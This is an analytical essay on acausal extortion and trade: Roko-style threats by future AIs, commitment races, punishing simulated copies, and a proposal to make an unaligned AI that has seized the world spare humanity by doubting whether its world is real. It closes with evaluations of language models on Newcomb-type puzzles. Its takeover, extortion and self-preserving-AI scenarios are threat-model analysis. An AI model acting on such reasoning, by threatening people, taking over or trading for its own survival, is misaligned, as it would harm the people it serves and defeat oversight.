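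DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, questions the claim that a firm policy of refusal makes threats pointless. The claim assumes that the threatener will choose the best response to that policy. But if Alice refuses Bob's threats whatever his policy is, so that he can't exploit her, Bob may ignore her policy for the same reason. He may expect most people to give in to a firm demand. If both follow whatever policy looked best before they learned about each other, they are playing Chicken with simultaneous moves, and each stands firm if confident enough that the other will back down.

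DiGiovanni expects that capable agents will usually avoid catastrophic conflict, but denies that being updateless guarantees this. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) argues that updateless agents with different initial beliefs may choose policies that clash. It finds no convincing reason to expect most superintelligences to share the beliefs or the idea of fairness that would prevent such clashes.

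Yudkowsky proposed a way to settle disagreements about fairness. Each side starts with the division it considers fair, then also accepts a series of divisions that are worse for both, such as 98 for itself and 99 for the other side instead of 100 each. If their ideas of fairness are not too far apart, the two sides will agree on a division somewhere in between, and neither gains by starting with a greedier demand. DiGiovanni replies that an AI confident that its opponent will back down may decline to take part, because making it safer for the opponent to demand more could encourage it to do so.

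In the running example, Bob can profit even if he ignores forecasts about individuals, provided enough people give in. Suppose his threat would make 30 people in 100 help. He gains 3,000 from them and loses 1,400 by punishing the 70 who refuse. Alice may suffer even if she is known to be a firm refuser, because other people are not firm refusers. Bob could save 20 by sparing her, but if others expected him to spare firm refusers, some of them would become firm too.

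*Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”* (2025) raises this objection to Yudkowsky's rock. A threatener might occasionally punish a rock to show other victims that becoming a rock will not save them. *Factors of extortion scenarios* also lists effects on third parties among the complications of real threats. In its simple example, someone demands $1,000 and can spend $500 to destroy the victim's $10,000. If the victim refuses, the threatener loses $500 by carrying out the threat, but makes a profit if this persuades even one other person to pay $1,000.

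### How defenders answer

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argues that agents don't need to rush to commit. An agent loses its chance to commit freely only when it works out what the other agent has committed to. It can therefore take as long as it likes to decide what to demand and what to refuse before it examines the other agent.

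Both sides may still demand slightly too much, so the post proposes punishments that grow with the overlap between their claims. Suppose each side claims 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus half a point for every point its own final share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, which is a small loss. If each had claimed 60%, the same rule would leave each with only 20%.

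Within days, the post's author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its policy of refusal and give in to anyone who committed without knowing about the exception. If many agents add it, committing early and in ignorance becomes a winning strategy, and agents again race to commit first. This happens even though people who don't know about the exception can't be responding to it, which makes it seem harmless.

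A commenter defended refusal on other grounds. When someone turns himself into a rock to make an unfair demand, refusing punishes his earlier decision to become one, even though the rock can no longer respond. If unfair demands began to succeed, people would learn to suspect every rock they met, and the trick would stop working. This defense works only if the earlier decision depends on how people respond to rocks, and DiGiovanni says nobody can guarantee that kind of dependence.

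The critics are right that a logical decision theory does not by itself prevent extortion, but their examples mostly concern agents that can learn about each other's commitments. Bob's commitment can frighten Alice into helping only if she finds out about it, and she can't examine Bob, an AI that nobody has built yet.

Bob might still punish her for the sake of his reputation, as a warning to his contemporaries. But he could threaten them directly.

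### Threats carried out by mistake

Someone who refuses to give in to a threat can also suffer because the threatener misjudged her. In Mechanical Blackmail, this happens when the blackmailer starts the program against someone who will not pay. Bob, by contrast, sees what Alice did before he acts, but he can still be wrong about why she refused.

If Alice gives in whenever she expects punishment and predicts Bob correctly 90% of the time, FDT recommends that Bob adopt a policy of punishing refusal. That policy is worth 88 to him, compared with 10 if he never punishes. He then punishes Alice in the 10% of cases where she refuses because she wrongly expected mercy. If he mistakes someone who would refuse regardless for someone like Alice, he harms her too, even though his threat could not have worked.

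The greater the threatened harm, the surer Alice must be before refusing that Bob wouldn't punish a firm refuser. If helping still loses her 10 but the harm is 10 million instead of 50, refusing is the better policy only if the chance of punishment is below one in a million. FDT therefore doesn't support ignoring every threat regardless of the harm threatened. But a rival AI might punish Bob's helpers just as severely, and comparing such tiny probabilities is as hard here as it was for enormous rewards.

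Alice can also give in occasionally without making threats profitable. If she helps one time in seven when Bob threatens her, and never when he doesn't, he still loses about 3 on average by threatening. She avoids some of the harm from his mistakes, but sometimes loses 10 by helping.

### For someone who has heard the argument

*Worrying less about acausal extortion* (Raemon, 2023) reports that about once a month, LessWrong's moderators hear from a new user worried about Roko's argument or something like it. These users partly fear that hearing the argument has made them targets, since Roko said the AI would single out people who had thought about it.

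A person who hears the argument learns that an AI might punish those who refuse to help, but not whether a particular future AI will. She would make the same choice in either case, so h1 and h0 are equal for her. An AI that punishes her, or a simulated copy of her, therefore spends resources on a policy that gained it no help. This holds even if she is frightened and has not firmly resolved to refuse. Such a resolution gives her further protection if she ever learns enough about an AI that its threats could influence her choice.

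In 2010, Yudkowsky advised against thinking about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive. Someone who has already spent weeks on the argument has probably learned a lot about decision theory but nothing about the code of an AI that does not exist.

She may still fear an AI that punishes people out of cruelty, or because its programmers gave it a fixed rule. Refusing would not deter such an AI, but the argument is no evidence that one is likely. If her help would make such an AI more likely to exist, giving in would increase the danger to everyone who refused.

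## When one party may be a simulated copy

In the cases so far, Bob could harm Alice only if she was still alive when he came to exist. Popular versions of Roko's argument avoid this limit by supposing that the AI would simulate her in detail and punish the copy. In a separate argument, people or their descendants instead simulate the AI to see how it treats humans, and reward it if it treats them well.

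### When the AI simulates the person

Suppose Alice dies before Bob exists, and Bob later runs one copy of her, starting on the day she decided whether to help. The copy has Alice's memories, sees what Alice saw and faces the same choice. The copy loses 10 if she helps, and Bob harms her by 50 if she refuses.

Someone in this position can't tell whether she is the original or the copy. If she thinks the two equally likely, she loses 25 on average by refusing and 10 by helping. She does better by helping whenever there is more than a 20% chance that she is a copy whom Bob would punish for refusing.

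She can reach this conclusion under CDT. If she is the copy, refusing would cause her to be punished later. Her help would be useless to Bob, since only the original could have given him anything, but she would have the same reason to help.

Adam Elga discussed a similar case in 2004. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from his base on the moon when people on Earth tell him they have made a duplicate of him in a replica of the base. They will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concluded, with some discomfort, that Dr. Evil should think he might well be the duplicate and should therefore surrender. Alice has only her own forecast that an AI might one day copy her, whereas Dr. Evil has heard from the people who made his duplicate.

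How she should respond to that forecast depends on how she counts copies. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI like Bob will run 99 copies of her. She could divide that 1% equally among the original and the 99 copies, which makes her 0.99% likely to be a copy. By this method, the probability would not exceed 1% even if Bob ran a billion copies. Alternatively, she could compare the expected number of copies, 0.99, with the one original, which makes her about 50% likely to be a copy. She should help only if the second method is right, and philosophers still disagree about which one is.

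### What punishing a copy would require

To copy Alice accurately, Bob would need a lot of information about her, and she may be long dead. He might learn from records where she lived and what she wrote, but many different minds would fit those records. An inaccurate copy could still wonder whether she was real, because she would have no true Alice to compare herself with. But her choice would be poor evidence of Alice's, and Bob would be punishing an invented person for what she did in the life he made up for her.

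The copy would also need to have experiences. Bob could predict many of Alice's choices without creating anyone who feels anything, just as people predict what a friend will order. Alice has no reason to fear such a prediction, because it can't suffer.

In some versions of the argument, Alice knows that she is the original but should care about the copy because the copy would be her. This depends on what makes someone the same person over time. If the same memories and character are enough, Alice might expect to wake up in Bob's simulation. If the same body or brain has to continue, the copy is someone else who remembers Alice's life. The first view has a problem if Bob runs two copies, because they would be two people and could not both be Alice in the ordinary sense.

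Alice might not want the copy to suffer even if it is someone else. But then she has the same reason to care about anyone an AI might simulate and harm, and helping to create an AI that does this would hardly protect them.

Bob also needs a motive to punish the copies. As with other punishments, CDT gives him none once the original has decided, and FDT gives him one only if her choice depended on his policy. Running copies can't create this dependence. A copy has to know as little about Bob as the original did, or she could tell which of them she was. If the original couldn't distinguish a Bob who punishes copies from one who doesn't, her choice would have been the same however many copies he ran.

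Bob might instead simulate Alice to find out how she responds to threats. A copy then has a causal reason to refuse, because Bob would learn from her refusal that threatening Alice is pointless. Someone who suspects she is a copy therefore needs to know why Bob is running the simulation before she can tell whether to help or refuse.

### When people simulate the AI

In the second argument, an unaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with what people want, has just taken over the world. It might spare humanity if it thought that it could be in a simulation and that the people running the simulation would reward it for doing so.

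Rolf Nelson proposed a version of this idea on the SL4 mailing list in 2007 as a way to deter a rogue AI. Nick Bostrom later called the general idea "anthropic capture" in *Superintelligence* (2014). The idea has also led people to write directly to a future AI. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) gives a hostile AI reasons not to exterminate humanity.

Nelson saw his idea as a possible last line of defence. In *Things that could go wrong* (2007), he warned that an AI might destroy the world before considering whether it was in a simulation, or might not reason about probabilities in the way the plan requires. Another early objection was that a rogue AI, before looking at the outside world, could change itself so that it could not understand such threats. Threats from anyone who simulated it would then have no effect.

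Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, offers the AI a reward instead. His proposal works as follows:

1. A civilisation builds a superintelligence that shares its goals, and goes on to control a large part of the universe.
2. It simulates many societies that are about to build AI. The simulations are good enough to fool a young AI that is only just able to take over. If computers can't achieve this, the civilisation uses real planets under an artificial sky.
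3. When an unaligned AI takes over one of these worlds, the civilisation watches how it behaves. To pass, the AI must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave the humans unharmed. It must also rewrite itself so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
4. The AI must rewrite itself before it becomes much more intelligent or starts testing whether its world is real.
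5. The civilisation gives an AI that passes ten planets in the real universe. An AI that fails can hope for a server to run on at best.

An AI that takes over the real world can't be sure it isn't in one of these simulations. It can spare the humans and still take everything beyond the Earth. As it expands, it will become more confident that its world is real, but by then it will have bound itself to leave the humans alone.

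### The odds the AI needs

Suppose the AI values every planet equally, and let s be the probability it gives to being in such a simulation.

| | The AI is in a simulation | The AI is in the real world |
|---|---|---|
| It spares the humans | Gains 10 planets | Loses 1 planet |
| It does not spare them | Gains nothing | Loses nothing |

Compared with not sparing the humans, sparing them is worth

10s − (1 − s) = 11s − 1

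The AI should therefore spare them if s is more than one in eleven, or about 9%.

An example from the discussion of the proposal shows how s could be much higher. Suppose half of all civilisations succeed in building an AI that shares their goals, and each of these runs two simulations in which an AI takes over. Out of 100 civilisations, 50 lose control to a real AI, and the other 50 run 100 simulated takeovers in total. An AI that knows only that it has taken over a civilisation with one planet should then put the probability that it is in a simulation at two-thirds. Sparing the humans is then worth about 6.3 planets to it.

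If only one civilisation in 100 succeeded and each successful one ran two simulations, there would be 99 real takeovers for every two simulated ones, so s would be about 2%. Each successful civilisation would have to run ten simulations to raise s above one in eleven. Alternatively, it could run fewer simulations and give the AI more planets in each, because an AI that values every planet equally cares only about the expected number.

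The AI might also lose more than a planet by sparing the Earth. Turning the whole Earth into a factory might let it spread into space sooner, and Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay could lose it up to one part in 100 million of the universe's reachable resources. That is far more than the ten planets offered as a reward. But if the civilisation offered one part in ten million instead, the reward would still be ten times the loss, and the AI would still only need s to be above one in eleven.

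Matolcsi would ask more of an AI that cares only about its own survival. In the simulations, such an AI would be certain to survive if it handed power to a successor that shared humanity's goals and would protect the AI. It would have a 50% chance of surviving if it only spared the humans, and at most a 25% chance if it harmed them. In the real world, it would lose little by handing over power, since the successor would keep it safe. Matolcsi admits that the AI might instead prefer to keep control of the universe and rescue simulated copies of itself.

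He wants every simulated AI to end up glad that it existed, partly so that the arrangement counts as an offer and not a threat. Nate Soares disagreed about AIs that care about the experiences of all their copies. He argued that creating many copies of such an AI and treating them badly if they refuse is a threat, which a sane AI would ignore.

### Whether enough worlds would succeed

Soares also doubted that successful civilisations would have enough resources to provide the rewards. The discussion assumes that the universe has many quantum branches, and that humanity succeeds in some and fails in others. Soares pointed out that a person can be 20% confident of success without believing that humanity succeeds in 20% of branches. They may think success is now either almost certain or almost impossible, without knowing which.

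If success would take 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds, it happens in only about one in 40 billion trillion (2^75) branches. Soares estimates that the survivors would struggle to buy a single star for the branches that failed, even if they spent everything they had.

Matolcsi replied that an AI has to consider any civilisation similar enough to ours to have thought of the same scheme, including those whose histories diverged from ours 200 years ago. Soares accepted that success is much more common if we include civilisations that split off decades ago, because small quantum events can change who is born. But civilisations that split off earlier also have many more failed worlds to rescue, and less reason to choose ours.

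Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that Soares's figure of one in 2^75 was hard to reconcile with Soares's own work. Suppose that Soares's life's work lowers the risk of an AI takeover by one in ten billion. A small quantum event 35 years ago could have decided whether someone like him was born, so that single event could have changed the risk by about the same amount, which is vastly more than one in 2^75. Soares answered that his figure applied to the last few years before a takeover, not to a whole lifetime. Greenblatt acknowledged that success in only one branch in ten billion would still leave the survivors in a weak bargaining position.

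Soares also objected that the survivors would not know what to offer. One AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, and people in a successful branch could hardly know which AI had killed their relatives elsewhere. But in Matolcsi's scheme, they only need to find out what the AI they are simulating wants. If they simulate the various AIs about as often as people really create them, an AI that wants obelisks has the same chance of being in a simulation as one that wants paperclips.

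Soares also argued that there are so many possible AIs that the survivors would almost never simulate any particular real one, so a real AI could be confident that it was real. Matolcsi answered that the AI doesn't know which details to expect in the real world either. The name of the person who built it, for example, is just as surprising in a real world as in a convincing simulation, so learning it should not change the AI's estimate of whether it is real. After the two discussed the terms of a bet on the question, Soares agreed that his argument was wrong and that the AI should take the offer if the simulations are convincing and it can't predict any difference between the goals of real and simulated AIs.

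A commenter called dxu then questioned the concession, arguing that the survivors have only an imperfect idea of what real histories look like, so most of their simulations would contain something unnatural. An AI that found nothing unnatural in its world would therefore have evidence that it was real. Soares agreed that this makes it hard to fool a superintelligence, but noted that the survivors could avoid the problem by waiting for nearby aliens to build an AI and testing that one in its natural surroundings.

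In that case, he argued, they would not need to hide. They could offer the AI a star in exchange for the stored minds of the species it had destroyed. He thought this better described what the scheme offers humanity, but found it less comforting because the buyers might be aliens who want human minds for their own reasons.

### Whether the survivors would pay

Matolcsi accepts that his scheme is a bad deal for someone who wants to fill as many planets as possible with happy people, since it gives away ten planets to save one. Soares thought the survivors might well reason this way. Matolcsi answered that the scheme needs only a few people who would rather save the Earth, and that he would contribute from his own share.

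Matolcsi proposed committing to this now, while he is afraid for his friends and family, because he might care less once they are safe. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, replied that nothing anyone does today can bind people who live after the danger has passed. He compared the promise to a child's vow to spend all the money he ever earns on comic books, which the adult will ignore. Matolcsi thought the adult might well keep a promise to spend one hundred-millionth of his money on toys. Wei Dai doubted this too. He argued that people today lose little by giving up a small part of a fortune, because they soon run out of good uses for more money, but that people who can turn every extra planet into something they value would lose more.

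If some successful civilisations don't run the scheme, the AI has less reason to think it is in a simulation. Suppose again that half of all civilisations succeed, and that each one that takes part runs two simulations. If half of the successful civilisations take part, s falls from two-thirds to one-half. The AI should still spare the humans, and should do so unless fewer than one in 20 takes part. The scheme can therefore work even if the AI has considerable doubt that civilisations will keep their promises, but not if it has strong reason to expect that almost all of them will break them.

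Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, pointed out that the AI could also run simulations after taking over, including large numbers of worlds in which young AIs lose nothing by ignoring the humans. If AIs win much more often than people do, these simulations could easily outnumber the ones that people run. Matolcsi replied that the rewards use far more resources than the simulations. Some people would give up many planets to save the Earth, but an AI that values all planets equally would not give up that many to gain one.

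### Whether the AI could tell

*What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects a simpler plan. Under that plan, today's developers would train an AI in artificial environments so that it never knew when it had reached the real world. The supplement says a smart AI could tell the difference with great confidence. Soares had earlier suggested that it could look for things that are hard to fake, such as a stock market's response to a superintelligence's trades.

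Matolcsi agrees that people today couldn't fool such an AI. His argument relies on a civilisation with vastly more computing power, which could also alter the simulated AI's senses and even its thoughts. According to the supplement, a superintelligence might worry a little about more advanced beings outside its universe, but this has little to do with the training its developers gave it.

The scheme also gives the AI a reason not to investigate whether it is in a simulation. By testing its world before rewriting itself, it keeps one more planet if the world is real but loses ten if the world is a simulation. An AI that thinks there is more than a one in eleven chance that it is in a simulation should therefore rewrite itself first. This works only if the AI is still that uncertain when it takes over, because an AI with strong evidence that its world is real has no reason under CDT to spare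 anyone.

Even an AI that accepts the offer may kill many people before it is in control. Matolcsi would make the reward smaller with each death, but an AI racing against rivals might accept the reduction to make sure it wins the rest of the universe. It might also think of so many other possible simulators, with such different wishes, that it ignores them all.

### A bet on one side and a trade on the other

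For an AI that doesn't know whether its world is real, the proposal is an ordinary bet. If it is in a simulation, sparing the humans causes the people outside to reward it. The AI therefore doesn't need EDT or FDT to accept, just as Alice doesn't need them when she fears that she is Bob's copy. For the same reason, Armstrong made an exception for agents that may be simulations when he argued against bargains made before the agent exists.

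For the civilisation that rewards the simulated AI, the arrangement is an acausal trade. That civilisation is already safe, and nothing it gives the simulated AI will cause a real one to spare anybody. The people it hopes to save live in other branches, which it can't affect. Its position is like Bob's after Alice has helped. Under CDT, it has no reason to reward the AI unless it values keeping its promises or being kind to the AI.

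FDT gives the civilisation a reason to pay if real AIs would treat humans differently depending on whether civilisations like it pay. An AI that has taken over the world is better placed than Alice to predict this, because it could study the people in that world and their records. It might then forecast fairly well what similar people would do if they had won. EDT may also favour paying, since the civilisation never learns what happened in the other branches and could treat its own choice as evidence about what happened there.

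Soares doubted that people today could claim much credit for such a rescue. He compared them to a child who watches a firefighter save someone and says he would do the same if he were big and strong. Matolcsi accepted the comparison for civilisations that split off from ours long ago, but not for branches that contain the same people as ours. Those people's decisions would be closely related to our own.

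Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the simulations were mostly a distraction and that the trade alone gave an AI reason to spare humans. An AI that follows a logical decision theory might spare them as part of a trade even when it knows its world is real, if it expects people elsewhere to predict this and reward it. Matolcsi kept the simulations because the first AI to take over might reason more like a CDT agent, and would then need to believe it could be in a simulation to have a reason to spare humans.

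The same reasoning suggests that people today may also be in a simulation, which Matolcsi considers quite likely. But if descendants of a civilisation like ours are running it to test an AI, they are watching how the AI behaves, not whether Alice helps it. He found no clear indication of what such simulators would want from people, beyond treating others decently.

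## Whether a future AI would reason this way

Bob may have a reason to reward Alice if he follows FDT, but she also needs a reason to think he will follow it. Defenders of the bargain argue that any capable AI would find such a theory convincing, or that agents who follow it would outcompete those who don't. Researchers have begun to test language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots, on the same puzzles.

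### What philosophers think

Philosophers who know the arguments well disagree even about Newcomb's problem. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) describes a 2020 survey of around 2,000 philosophers. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 1,071 answered the question on Newcomb's problem, of whom 39% accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes, 31% favoured one box, and 31% gave some other answer. Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer.

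Specialists lean much further towards two boxes. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a breakdown of the same data, reports that 73% of 48 decision theorists chose two boxes and 21% chose one.

If Bob adopted the majority view of these specialists, he would keep his resources. But the survey recorded what people believe, and an AI's choices will depend on how its developers design and train it. The specialists' disagreement shows that intelligence and careful study have not led people to one theory, so Alice can't infer Bob's theory from his intelligence alone. A defender might expect a superintelligence to settle the question. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni answers that every measure we have by which one-boxing is better already assumes what it is meant to prove.

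One-boxing is also a poor guide to whether someone would reward Alice. Suppose she is certain that Bob will exist and treats him as a philosopher drawn at random from those who answered. Only the 31% who favour one box are likely to share FDT's reason for rewarding her. To bring her p above 0.2, nearly two-thirds of these one-boxers would have to reward her after seeing that she had helped. One-boxers who follow EDT would not, and the question about Newcomb's problem doesn't distinguish them from other one-boxers.

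### Whether FDT agents would prevail

The argument from selection does not depend on which decision theory is correct. If agents who follow FDT end up with more resources, competition should make such agents more common.

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, had FDT compete against other decision theories in an evolutionary model. He reports that FDT performs well in classical problems of game theory, as well as in the puzzles its inventors used to defend it. Since all the theories are meant to maximise expected utility, he argues that we should adopt whichever does this best. He assumes that a good decision procedure is deterministic, so that it gives the same output whenever it receives the same problem. Even an agent that tosses a coin decides deterministically to do so.

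How far such a result applies to real AIs depends on which agents meet and what they know about each other. Suppose 80% of a population follows FDT and the rest follows CDT. Random pairs play a prisoner's dilemma once, with the payoffs from Soares and Fallenstein's copying example (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects).

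| | Average for an FDT agent | Average for a CDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Players can tell which theory the other follows | 1.8 | 1 |
| Players can't tell | 1.6 | 2.6 |

When the players can recognise each other, FDT agents cooperate only among themselves and do better than CDT agents. When they can't, FDT agents still cooperate, because if they all defected, each would get 1 instead of 1.6. But CDT agents defect, and each gets 1 more than an FDT agent does. If agents who earn more leave more descendants, the FDT agents' share of the population will shrink to half. Below half, they defect too, and everyone gets 1.

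This illustrates DiGiovanni's main reply to the argument from selection, which is that an agent can maximise expected utility by its own theory's standard and still gain fewer resources than its rivals. He makes a similar complaint about a 2014 argument that updateless decision theory (UDT) succeeds more often than other theories. That argument defined success as the average an agent could expect before observing anything, which is what UDT tells agents to maximise.

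CDT agents can also get many of the same benefits by committing themselves in advance. Soares gives an example of two traders who know that a market will offer them one of two deals, with equal probability. In one deal, the first trader gains $1,000,000 and the second loses $1. In the other, the amounts are reversed. The traders can't pay each other afterwards. If both will accept whichever deal comes, each gains almost $500,000 on average. Soares says that agents with a logical decision theory can simply accept the deal when it arrives. DiGiovanni replies that CDT agents who foresee the offer could commit themselves to accepting it. If they haven't done so, switching to a logical decision theory at the last moment helps only if their decisions are closely linked, which consulting the same theory doesn't guarantee.

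The strength of any selection for FDT also depends on how often problems like Newcomb's occur. Soares thinks they are everywhere, because people reveal how they make decisions. For example, a job candidate who is going to be bold in an interview will look confident from the start, and the interviewer will respond to that. DiGiovanni attributes the candidate's success to ordinary causes, since resolving to be bold makes her look confident, and CDT can recommend that resolution.

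A reader objected that if CDT agents have to commit themselves to act like FDT agents, selection favours FDT after all. DiGiovanni answered that selection favours agents whom others treat well after observing them, so an agent gains no advantage by paying when nobody observed it beforehand. He allowed that FDT might be the simplest rule covering both kinds of case, but expected selection to work against it if the unnecessary payments were large.

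Selection therefore favours Bob rewarding Alice only if AIs that reward their helpers receive more help than AIs that don't. If people can't accurately predict what AIs will do, both kinds receive the same help, and each reward leaves the AI that gives it 20 behind the AI that doesn't. So the argument from selection can't make up for what Alice doesn't know.

### What training favours

An AI's training may influence its choices long before it competes with other AIs. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different acts and becomes more likely to repeat those that bring reward. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier result by Bell and colleagues about a common form of this training, in which the system learns how valuable each act is. When the environment responds to the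 system's policy, such training can settle only on "ratifiable" policies. A policy is ratifiable if an agent who expects to follow it sees nothing to gain by doing something else.

Taking one box in Newcomb's problem is not ratifiable. A system that has settled on taking only box B will usually find it full. If it takes both boxes as a random experiment that the predictor did not foresee, it gets the million and another $1,000. It learns that taking both pays better and starts doing so. The predictor eventually notices and leaves box B empty, but taking both still pays $1,000 more than taking one. Scott Garrabrant, whom DiGiovanni cites, described the same process in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate the learner. Even a system designed to follow EDT learns to defect, because its random defections don't affect what the opponent predicts.

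Some evidence suggests that training on such games can also change which theory a language model endorses. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes training Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 on twin prisoner's dilemmas with reinforcement learning. In 1,000 samples, the trained model was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory as it was before training. The change extended beyond the game to abstract questions.

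Other training methods could give different results. Aryal and colleagues built a small learning agent that judges policies by their worst plausible outcome, and it chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem. When an observation rules out a possibility, the agent still counts the value its policy would have had there. Bob needs to do something similar to reward Alice after seeing that she has helped. The agent shows that such a design is possible, but it handles only simple problems with a finite number of outcomes and no changing situation to track, so it doesn't show that powerful AIs will have this design.

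Developers could also leave the decision to people instead of the AI. DiGiovanni suggests instructing AIs to be cautious about difficult questions of decision theory that they might otherwise settle without consulting people. If developers gave Bob this instruction, Alice would need to predict what those people would tell him.

### What language models say about the puzzles

Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues have assembled a dataset of questions about problems like Newcomb's. Each model gets a capability score, which reflects how well it works out what EDT and CDT recommend, and a separate attitude score, which reflects which theory's answers it favours. A model could have a high capability score while rejecting either theory.

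Anthropic used the dataset in 2026 to evaluate its model Claude Opus 4.7 and found that more capable models tended to favour EDT, as Oesterheld and colleagues had found with earlier models. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on Anthropic's evaluation, adds that another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos, scored close to the maximum for capability but did not endorse all of EDT's answers. When asked directly, Opus 4.7 denied endorsing EDT.

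The commentary suggests that the models may be moving towards FDT, which the dataset doesn't measure directly. One of the dataset's creators replied that EDT and FDT give the same answer to almost all the questions, so the trend fits either theory. Only a few questions resemble Parfit's hitchhiker or the counterfactual mugging, where the theories can differ.

Emery Cooper, another of its creators, examined 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. FDT and EDT recommend the same answer on 13 of them, so there the model did not fully agree with either theory. EDT with updating differed from the updateless theories on only two questions. Of the remaining two, one was unclear and the other mentioned EDT by name. These results give little support to the idea that Opus 4.7 departs from EDT because it follows FDT.

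Cooper left out 16 further questions because the answers may depend on something other than decision theory. One asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her program will learn to act more like CDT than EDT. Opus 4.7 said no in all four trials. This is labeled the CDT answer in the dataset, but a model could give it because it thinks the programmer doesn't need a warning.

Less formal tests point towards FDT. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports that leading models from early 2026 take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem. FDT recommends both choices, but so does EDT if one accepts the tickle defence. In the comparison published with the Kimi experiment, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT in all 100 trials.

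Models learn from human writing that may include the arguments for FDT, so these answers could partly repeat their training data. Even a sincere endorsement of FDT would not tell Alice whether a model would reward her after seeing that it already had her help. An FDT agent that takes its own existence as given would still refuse to reward her for having created it. One contributor to the dataset also doubts that FDT clearly differs from an updateless version of EDT in any known case. Whether a model would reward her therefore matters more to Alice than which of the two theories it says it prefers.

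The dataset's creators tentatively plan to add more questions that measure updatelessness separately.

### What models do when they are told they are alike

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, studied choices in games instead of opinions about theories. They tested nine models in a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the population example above. They asked each model to maximise its own points and gave it a similarity score, from 0% to 100%, for how similarly it and the other player made decisions. Both players knew this score. The researchers collected ten answers from each model at each similarity level.

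Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. With a score, the results differed sharply:

| Model | Cooperation as the similarity score rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from 0% to 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls to 0% |
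| GPT 5.4 mini | Stays at 0% |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices throughout and cooperates slightly more at higher scores |

Kundu and colleagues explain the main pattern with a simple calculation. Suppose an agent who switches from defecting to cooperating expects the other player to switch too with probability b, and otherwise to keep defecting. Then

V(cooperate) = 2b

V(defect) = 1

She should cooperate if b is above 0.5. Most of the models needed a somewhat higher score before cooperating. Adding 3 points to what each player gained from the other's cooperation lowered the threshold to 0.2. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated nearly every time once the score reached somewhere between 10% and 30%.

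GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason as CDT recommends, treating the other player's choice as independent of its own even at 100% similarity. Among the models that cooperated, more explanations relied on the players reasoning alike as the similarity score rose. Appeals to the good of both players were rare. These models seem to have cooperated because they expected to gain by it, although a model's written reasoning may not fully explain its choice.

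The study also covered a three-player public goods game, the traveller's dilemma (a prisoner's dilemma with more than two options), the stag hunt and Chicken. Similarity increased cooperation much less in the three-player game. In the stag hunt and Chicken, it mainly affected choices when the score was low.

Many of the models largely ignored where the score came from. When the prompt said that it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek and Gemma, of the five models tested, recognised it as meaningless. Even these two sometimes cooperated at a score of 100%, one about a quarter of the time and the other about two-thirds. Wording also mattered, as Claude's cooperation no longer fell sharply at high scores once the prompt named a test as the source of the score.

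The models also tended to overestimate how similar they were. Their answers often differed on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. When the researchers based the similarity score on how often the answers matched, the models nearly always defected and earned an average of 1.016 points. When the models instead judged their similarity by reading each other's answers and explanations, the average rose to about 1.62.

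FDT requires a model to check whether the other player's choice depends on its own, and a model that cooperates because of a meaningless score isn't doing that. If Bob reasoned this way, he might reward someone who resembled him but had only guessed what he would do, and refuse to reward someone who had read his code correctly. Alice could benefit from such a mistake, but she would have to predict it before he existed.

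### From one-boxing to repaying a helper

In these games, both players choose without seeing what the other has done, so EDT and FDT can both recommend cooperation, and a model that cooperates might be following either. Bob, however, chooses after he has received Alice's help, when EDT recommends keeping his resources. None of these experiments puts a model in Bob's position, where it would lose something of its own by rewarding help it has already received. The dataset's few questions like Parfit's hitchhiker come closest, but in those a model only says what it would choose in a hypothetical case.

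A direct test would be a two-move game in which a first player can give up 10 points to give a model 100, and the model can then give up 20 to give the first player 50. In half the games, the first player would see an accurate forecast of the model's choice before deciding whether to help, and in the other half the first player would have to guess. The model would be told whether the first player had seen a forecast, that this was the last round, and that nobody else would learn what it did.

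A model that follows CDT should not pay in either case, and neither should one that follows EDT and knows it has been helped. An FDT model should pay only a player who had seen the forecast and would otherwise have refused. A grateful model might pay in both cases, so the difference between the payment rates in the two cases would be more informative than the overall rate. Even from a large difference, Alice would learn only about the models tested, and she would still have to judge whether the AI that holds her reward would choose as they did.
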